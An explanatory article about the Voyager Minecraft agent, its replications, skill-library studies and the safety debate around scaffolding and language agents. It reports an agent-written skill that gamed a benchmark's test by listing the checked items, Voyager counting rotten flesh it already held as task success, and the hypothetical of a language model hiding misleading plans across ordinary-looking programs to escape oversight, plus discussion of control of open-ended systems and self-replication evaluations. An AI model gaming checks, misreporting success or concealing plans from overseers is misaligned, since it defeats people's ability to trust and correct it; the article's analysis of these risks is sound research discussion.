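The Voyager paper argues that Voyager learned as it played, because GPT-4's existing knowledge of Minecraft was not enough to explain the agent's performance. AutoGPT also used GPT-4 but progressed much more slowly, and GPT-4 often wrote faulty programs that it could fix only after seeing the error. The paper calls this kind of learning "in-context lifelong learning", meaning that the agent improves through what goes into its prompts.

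One way to separate recall from learning is to change the game's rules so that GPT-4's prior knowledge of them is wrong. *ADAM* (Yu and Lu, 2024) did this by altering the crafting recipes. It compared Voyager with a new agent, also called ADAM, which doesn't rely on remembered recipes. ADAM starts with actions labeled only with letters. It tries an action several times with every known item in its inventory and records which items appear and disappear. A language model then predicts which items the action requires, and ADAM tests the prediction by removing those items one at a time. If the action still works without a crafting table, for example, the table isn't required. ADAM gradually builds a map of the tech tree from the confirmed links.

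Both agents used a later version of GPT-4, and each had three runs of up to 200 steps. "Diamond" here means obtaining a diamond, which is easier than making a diamond tool.

| Agent and rules | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager, normal recipes | 8 ± 2 (3/3) | 10 ± 3 (3/3) | 27 ± 11 (3/3) | 113 ± 41 (2/3) |
| Voyager, altered recipes | 95 ± 33 (2/3) | 152 ± 43 (2/3) | none (0/3) | none (0/3) |
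| ADAM, normal recipes | 23 ± 5 (3/3) | 33 ± 8 (3/3) | 53 ± 16 (3/3) | 68 ± 21 (3/3) |
| ADAM, altered recipes | 28 ± 4 (3/3) | 52 ± 14 (3/3) | 94 ± 27 (3/3) | 109 ± 34 (2/3) |

The first row reports a useful replication. Yu and Lu had no reason to favor Voyager, and their figures for wooden, stone and iron tools are close to the original ones.

With altered recipes, Voyager took about 12 times as long to make a wooden tool and never made an iron one. ADAM slowed down too, but it still obtained diamonds in two of three runs. Much of Voyager's speed therefore depended on GPT-4 having memorized the real recipes.

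One important reason to discount the size of this effect is that Yu and Lu kept Voyager's in-game messages about missing ingredients, which they acknowledge may not have matched the new recipes. Voyager may therefore have received false information from the one source that could have corrected GPT-4's memory. A fairer test would have updated the messages to match the new recipes or removed them. ADAM could also start its experiments with any items it had already discovered, an advantage Voyager lacked.

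Voyager's failure is more likely due to what it stores than to an inability of GPT-4 to work out unfamiliar rules. Given ADAM's records from the altered game, GPT-4 proposed causes that led to a correct result in all 35 trials, while Llama-2-70B, a weaker open model, did so in 16. Voyager keeps the programs that worked and the names of the tasks that failed, but it has no place to record that a recipe turned out to be different, so it loses what the failed attempts revealed once it abandons a task.

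### Whether agents reuse the skills they write

Wang and colleagues show several skills that call earlier ones, but they don't report how often this happened. Later work on similar systems suggests they should have counted.

In *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si examined two systems that build libraries for solving mathematics problems. LEGO-Prover writes computer-checked proofs and saves lemmas (small proved results) for later proofs. Of the more than 20,000 lemmas it saved, about 6% appeared in the prompts that led to a successful proof, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE saves Python functions. When the researchers reran it on 3,201 test questions, its final libraries held 15 functions, and they counted three successful reuses.

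Both systems reportedly outperformed earlier methods, so something other than reuse was probably responsible. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested this by preventing reuse. LEGO-Prover solved only one problem fewer when each problem had its own library, although this test covered just 12 problems. TroVE did better without its library on three of the four topics tested, and the improvement was statistically significant on two. They credit the systems' gains over earlier methods to repeated attempts, error correction and, in TroVE's case, a majority vote among 15 answers.

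A stored program could also help as an example for the model to imitate, even if no later program calls it. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) looked for this "soft reuse" in LEGO-Prover and found that its lemmas were too specific to help with other problems. Many of Voyager's stored programs are similarly narrow.

These results don't transfer directly to Voyager. Competition mathematics problems have little in common with one another, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that their dataset offered few chances for reuse. In Minecraft, almost every advanced item requires wood, a crafting table and a furnace, so a program for making a furnace is useful many times. Still, Voyager's own ablations are consistent with these results, since removing the check that lets GPT-4 correct its mistakes hurt performance much more than removing the library.

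The idea of a skill library has spread beyond games. In October 2025 Anthropic introduced Agent Skills, folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can open when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million such skills and tested whether they help on 87 professional tasks, from financial analysis to cybersecurity, each with an automatic test of the result. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills that people had selected and checked raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

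Skills that the agents wrote for themselves made them worse. Li and colleagues tested this with three of the 18 combinations.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The SkillsBench result concerns skills that the agent had not tested, so it is not strong evidence against Voyager's approach. Li and colleagues told the agent to write its skills before solving the task, and a fresh copy of the agent then had to use them. Voyager stores a program only after running it and judging that it worked.

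Some of the losses also had little to do with the quality of the skills. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI attempts that Li and colleagues sampled, the agent never mentioned the skills it had written. In one Claude Code attempt, the agent used up its time writing the skill and never got to the task. The clearest success was a kind of cheating, in which the skill listed the exact items that the automatic test would check.

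The size of the loss is also uncertain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on agent skills, reports an earlier version of SkillsBench in which self-written skills lowered performance by only 1.3 percentage points on average, and it calls for independent replication. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), a study of automatic skill improvement, notes that the benchmark's tasks changed between versions, so their results are not directly comparable. In both versions, self-written skills did not help on average.

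Another SkillsBench result may explain why Voyager did so well without its library. Curated skills helped most in natural science, adding 28.8 percentage points, and least in mathematics and software engineering, adding about 10 to 12. Li and colleagues think this is because models' training already covers mathematics and software better. GPT-4's training also covered a lot about Minecraft, so Voyager's library may have had less to add. A library might help more in the altered game, where what the model learned in training is wrong, but Yu and Lu did not compare Voyager with and without one.

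### Agents that play from the screen

Yu and Lu also tested how much Voyager depends on the hidden game information it receives, such as block names and coordinates. Voyager found a river in two of three attempts with this information and in none of three without it, which is unsurprising because it couldn't see the game. ADAM, which had a second model that described screenshots in words, found the river in two of three attempts without the hidden information.

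ADAM still relies on ready-made actions for gathering and crafting, as Voyager does. Yu and Lu estimate that agents controlling the game frame by frame take roughly 10,000 steps for a task, compared with about 100 for Voyager or ADAM.

Much of the prominent work since then has been on agents of this kind. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 (2025) learned from recordings of people playing, then practised inside its own learned simulation of Minecraft. It then obtained diamonds in the real game using only screen images, a mouse and a keyboard. SIMA 2, also from DeepMind in 2025, combines a Gemini language model with keyboard and mouse control and plays many different games. DeepMind's tests of SIMA 2 in unfamiliar surroundings included MineDojo. These agents have to recognise a tree, walk up to it and hold down the correct button to get any wood, so Voyager's iteration counts are little help in comparing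 it with them.

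## How the work was discussed as an advance in AI capabilities

Fan announced Voyager in May 2023 and described generally capable, autonomous agents as the next frontier of AI. Wang and colleagues were more restrained in the paper, calling Voyager a starting point for building powerful generalist agents "without tuning the model parameters". The work mattered to people who study AI risk because it left those parameters unchanged. If a team with no access to GPT-4's weights can make it much more capable, tests of GPT-4 alone may miss some of what people can do with it.

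### Press coverage

The project's website, published under the MineDojo name, lists 29 outlets that covered Voyager and quotes four. WIRED's summary suggested that the technology behind ChatGPT could automate many workplace tasks. TechCrunch called Voyager an "expert Minecraft player", and a site called Ruetir said it played "better than anyone else". HotHardware told readers that AI was probably better at the game than they were, in an article titled *NVIDIA Has GPT-4 Playing Minecraft And Its Bot Building Skills Are Impressive*.

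The paper doesn't support the comparisons with people, because Wang and colleagues tested Voyager only against other text agents. The Decoder was more careful, noting that Voyager could not see the game and needed human feedback to build a house.

WIRED's suggestion about office work is more plausible, since Voyager's method (write a program, run it, read the error, try again) isn't specific to Minecraft. But Minecraft suits this method unusually well. Its recipes are fixed, so the team could write functions that report which ingredient is missing, and the inventory usually shows whether a task is done. Much office work has neither fixed recipes nor such a simple check, and someone would also have to write basic functions for it, like Voyager's `mineBlock` and `craftItem`.

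### Why scaffolding matters for safety testing

Safety researchers have written little about Voyager. The most useful discussion is in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), which is about how much people can improve an AI system after its developer has finished the expensive part of training. Davidson and colleagues call these improvements post-training enhancements. Examples include better prompts, access to tools such as a web browser, further training on a small dataset, and scaffolding. They discuss Voyager in four sentences, as an example of scaffolding.

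To compare these methods, Davidson and colleagues estimate how much additional training computation would have produced the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation $C$ reaches some score once it has the enhancement, and an unenhanced model would need $C'$ to reach the same score. Then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

A gain of 5 means the enhancement improved performance on that test as much as training with five times the computation would. Most of the measurable methods had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. With the agent program LATS, GPT-3.5 outperformed an ordinarily prompted GPT-4 on a set of programming problems. GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 10, although LATS used roughly 80 times as much computation to answer each problem.

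These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they warn that a high gain can mean only that extra training doesn't help much on the chosen test. They give no figure for Voyager because a language model cannot play Minecraft without scaffolding, so there is no unenhanced score to compare with.

A bare language model fails at Minecraft partly because it only produces text and cannot move a character, so some of what Voyager adds is just a connection to the game, along with routines that people wrote for walking and fighting. For a safety evaluator, however, it may not matter much whether a new ability comes from such additions. Davidson and colleagues also describe an agent in which GPT-4 controlled laboratory equipment and synthesised several chemicals, and the connection to the equipment was a large part of that ability too.

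Davidson and colleagues recommend that future work compare different agent programs that use the same model, which is a fairer way to measure the effect of scaffolding. The Voyager experiments already include such a comparison. AutoGPT and Voyager both used GPT-4 and had access to the game, but Voyager found about three times as many items. An evaluator who had tested GPT-4 only with AutoGPT would have greatly underestimated what the model could do in Minecraft.

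The model mattered at least as much as the scaffolding. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did. This implies about 11 items for the GPT-3.5 version, fewer than AutoGPT's average of 19 with GPT-4. Voyager's better scaffolding therefore did not make up for having a weaker model write the code, even though GPT-4 still chose the tasks and checked the results. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in other systems, where many enhancements only start to work once a model is large enough. A scaffold that fails with today's model may therefore work unchanged with the next one.

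Davidson and colleagues argue that evaluators should test a model for dangerous abilities with the best enhancements available, and should treat the result as a lower bound because somebody may later find better enhancements. Developers can also leave a safety buffer by introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. As an example, the paper cites a 2023 policy in which Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded as little as 10% of the time, and considered the threshold reached if the model passed half of the tasks.

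Evaluators were already building agents for this purpose. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2023 evaluation in which researchers built four agents and tested whether they could acquire resources and copy themselves. The agents could find a password in a set of files, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet. As with Voyager, this failure shows only that those particular agents couldn't do the task.

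Scaffolding also weakens a proposal to regulate AI by monitoring the large training runs that only a few companies can afford. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million. Voyager required no training, so a regulator who watched only for large training runs would not have noticed it.

Voyager depended on a commercial model, however, which gave the provider some control. Davidson and colleagues suggest that providers monitor how customers use their models and restrict access if someone builds a dangerous application. That would have worked for Voyager in 2023, when Wang and colleagues said that GPT-3.5 and open-source models could not write good enough code. But they expected better open-source models to remove this limitation, and a provider cannot restrict access to a model that people run on their own computers.

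### Voyager as an early open-ended system

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that an AI system cannot become superhuman across many fields unless it keeps producing new knowledge, and that training on a fixed set of human data is unlikely to give it this ability. They list Voyager among existing open-ended systems and describe it as an early example of self-improvement without changes to a model's weights.

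Their definition of "open-ended" is stricter than the usual one of having no fixed final goal. It involves an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, which could be aircraft designs, game strategies or programs, and who tries to predict what comes later. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting item number $T$ after seeing the first $t$ items. The system is novel if, however much the observer has already seen, something harder to predict always lies further ahead:

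$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the series always makes a given later item easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system must produce output that is both novel and learnable to an observer. A television that shows random noise fails because once the observer has learned how the noise is distributed, there is nothing new to learn. One that keeps switching to unrelated channels also fails, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

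Hughes and colleagues don't apply the definition to Voyager. Its skills are plausibly learnable, since later programs often build on earlier ones, but novelty is harder to establish because the experiments stopped after 160 prompting iterations and Minecraft has a limited number of items to discover. Hughes and colleagues describe another agent, AdA, whose behaviour stopped becoming more novel after about a month of training because its simulated world and its neural network were too limited. They call such a system "finitely" open-ended, and Voyager is open-ended in at most this sense.

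The answer also depends on the observer. Someone who has never played Minecraft may be surprised when Voyager smelts iron and makes a compass, but an experienced player would expect most of it, and GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text by experienced players. Voyager made discoveries in the sense that it obtained things it hadn't obtained before. Hughes and colleagues ultimately want such systems to discover things people don't know, and Voyager found nothing of that kind about Minecraft.

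On safety, Hughes and colleagues cite Voyager as an example of how the leading open-ended systems still operated in narrow simulations. They expect the danger to grow when such systems act in broader settings or in the real world. Open-ended systems are difficult to control because people usually control an agent through its objective, and these systems may not have a well-defined objective and are unpredictable by design. People also need to understand what a system produces to supervise it, which becomes harder as its products become more complex. Hughes and colleagues say that how to steer such a system without making it less open-ended is an unsolved problem.

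Voyager was fairly easy to steer. A person could edit the curriculum prompt or replace the curriculum altogether, as the team did when it had Voyager build a house. But Voyager was a weak system that did little beyond gathering, crafting and fighting in Minecraft, so this is limited evidence of how easy it would be to steer a more capable one.

### Whether readable plans make agents safer

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in a 2023 essay that agents like Voyager were good news for safety. They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research. The essay names Voyager only once, in a list of "language agents", their term for programs that call a language model repeatedly and store their goals, beliefs and plans as text. Their main example is a simulated town whose inhabitants plan their days with the help of GPT-3.5.

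The essay addresses three familiar problems with agents trained by reinforcement learning:

- The reward may not match what the designers wanted. One agent was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and received a reward for the height of the red brick's underside, so it learned to flip the brick over.
- The agent may learn the wrong goal from its training environment. An agent that had collected shields as protection from monsters went on collecting them when there were no monsters.
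- Nobody can easily read a neural network's weights to find out why it acted as it did.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent largely avoids these problems. A person can tell it in English to put the red brick on top of the blue one, and the language model has enough common sense to interpret the instruction. Anyone can then read the agent's plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini illustrate how much this might matter by revising estimates from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He had put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI at about 10%, assuming that people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. He reached this figure by multiplying the probabilities of several claims, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The table shows his numbers and two versions of the revision.

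| Claim | Carlsmith | Large revision | Smaller revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that doesn't seek power is much harder to build than AGI that might | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some AGI systems encounter situations that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All of the above | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

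Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judged that language agents make two of the claims "very substantially" less likely. The revised numbers in the table are based on two readings of that phrase, a tenfold reduction and a reduction by half, rather than on measurements. The argument therefore depends on whether language agents are in fact much easier to control.

Voyager partly supports this claim. Its tasks, programs and critiques are all text, and a person can read a function called `craftWoodenAxe` much more easily than the weights of MineDojo's agent. Wang and colleagues also present this readability as an advantage.

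But a goal in plain English doesn't guarantee that the agent will judge its success correctly. Even when the task is clearly to kill a zombie, Voyager can count rotten flesh it already had as proof of success. This is similar to the problem with the Lego brick.

Readable code also helps only if someone reads it carefully. The bug in `craftWoodenPlanks` is visible in a short program that Wang and colleagues chose to print in their paper. Voyager runs without human supervision, and to catch such errors a person would have to inspect every new program before later programs used it.

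Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a more serious objection, that the language model inside the agent might develop its own goals and write misleading plans. They think this is unlikely because the model doesn't know that its answers control an agent. This assumption is already false for Voyager, because the prompt for writing code includes the sentence "Your function will be reused for building more complex functions", which gives GPT-4 at least some information about the larger system. Their other argument is stronger. Because nobody updates the model's weights while the agent runs, a plan that lasts longer than one call would have to be stored in the agent's memory (in Voyager, the skill library and the task lists), where people could find it. They would still have to recognise the plan, which could be hard if it were spread across many ordinary-looking programs.

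They argue only that, if developers are going to invest in agents, language agents are the safest kind. They do not recommend making agents more capable, and they say it may be safer not to build agents at all. They also concede that language agents may be worse at tasks that require practice, which would give companies a reason to go back to reinforcement learning.

### The broader-impacts statement

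Wang and colleagues discuss risk in two sentences. They describe Minecraft as "a safe and harmless 3D video game environment". They add that they designed Voyager to apply to other areas, such as robotics, and that using it on physical robots would require additional attention and safety constraints set by people.

This is reasonable as a description of the experiment, since a bad program in Minecraft wastes some of the agent's time and perhaps kills its character, but it is too narrow as a discussion of where the method might lead. It treats a physical body as the main source of danger, but Voyager acts by writing and running JavaScript, and a similar agent with access to email, files or a payment system could do harm without a robot. WIRED had already pointed to office work as an application, and the team quoted that passage on its website.

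The statement also doesn't cover the features that distinguish Voyager from a program that follows instructions. Voyager chooses its own tasks, decides whether it has succeeded, and reuses code that no person has checked. Outside a game, each of these would need some restriction, such as limits on which tasks the agent may choose or human approval before it stores a new program. Wang and colleagues mention "safety constraints" but don't specify any.

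### What Fan and Anandkumar said, and what they did next

Fan was the project's main public voice. In an Nvidia podcast interview that Yee summarised, Fan defined agents as models that can take actions, see the consequences and improve themselves. He had wanted to know whether an agent could do open-ended and even creative things when given any instruction in ordinary language. He expected language models to have strong applications in software, games and robotics, and he expected conversations about AI safety to become more pressing.

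Anandkumar said much less about Voyager in public than Fan did. She discussed MineDojo in a podcast interview that was mostly about AI for science. In another interview, summarised by ACM, a professional society for computer scientists, she talked about AI systems that follow commands combining text and images, for example to rearrange chess pieces, and that can do new tasks without having seen examples. This description fits VIMA, a robotics project she worked on with Fan and Wang, better than Voyager, which could not process images. Fan's statements about autonomous agents are therefore not a reliable guide to Anandkumar's views on such agents or their risks.

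Anandkumar continued to work on related ideas in Eureka, a paper she co-authored with Fan, Wang and others later in 2023. In it, GPT-4 writes reward functions for reinforcement learning. The system trains a simulated robot with each function, reports the results to GPT-4 and prompts it for improved versions. This loop resembles Voyager's, and it addresses the problem MineDojo began with, the difficulty of writing rewards by hand. Eureka's rewards outperformed human experts' on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. Hughes and colleagues cite Eureka as an example of a language model improving a collection of programs, but note that such systems still worked only in specific areas.

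LeanAgent (2024), another project Anandkumar co-authored, applies lifelong learning to mathematics. It works through collections of theorems written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and it proved more than 150 theorems for which the collections had no formal proof. Like Voyager, it starts with easier tasks and gradually moves to harder ones, but it also trains part of its own model as it goes, which Voyager does not, so it has to deal with catastrophic forgetting directly.

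Fan moved further towards robotics. In 2024 he and Zhu, who shared advising credit for MineDojo with Anandkumar, started a research group at Nvidia for generalist embodied agents. Its best-known project, GR00T, trains models to control humanoid robots. The goal is still a generally capable agent, as with Voyager, but the model is no longer fixed because a robot needs fine control of movement, which Mineflayer provided for Voyager.

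The closest commercial parallel to Voyager's skill library is the skill folders that companies began to offer for their agents in 2025, such as Anthropic's Agent Skills. Both keep reusable skills outside the model, but this alone doesn't show that Voyager influenced the products, since programmers had kept libraries of reusable code for decades.
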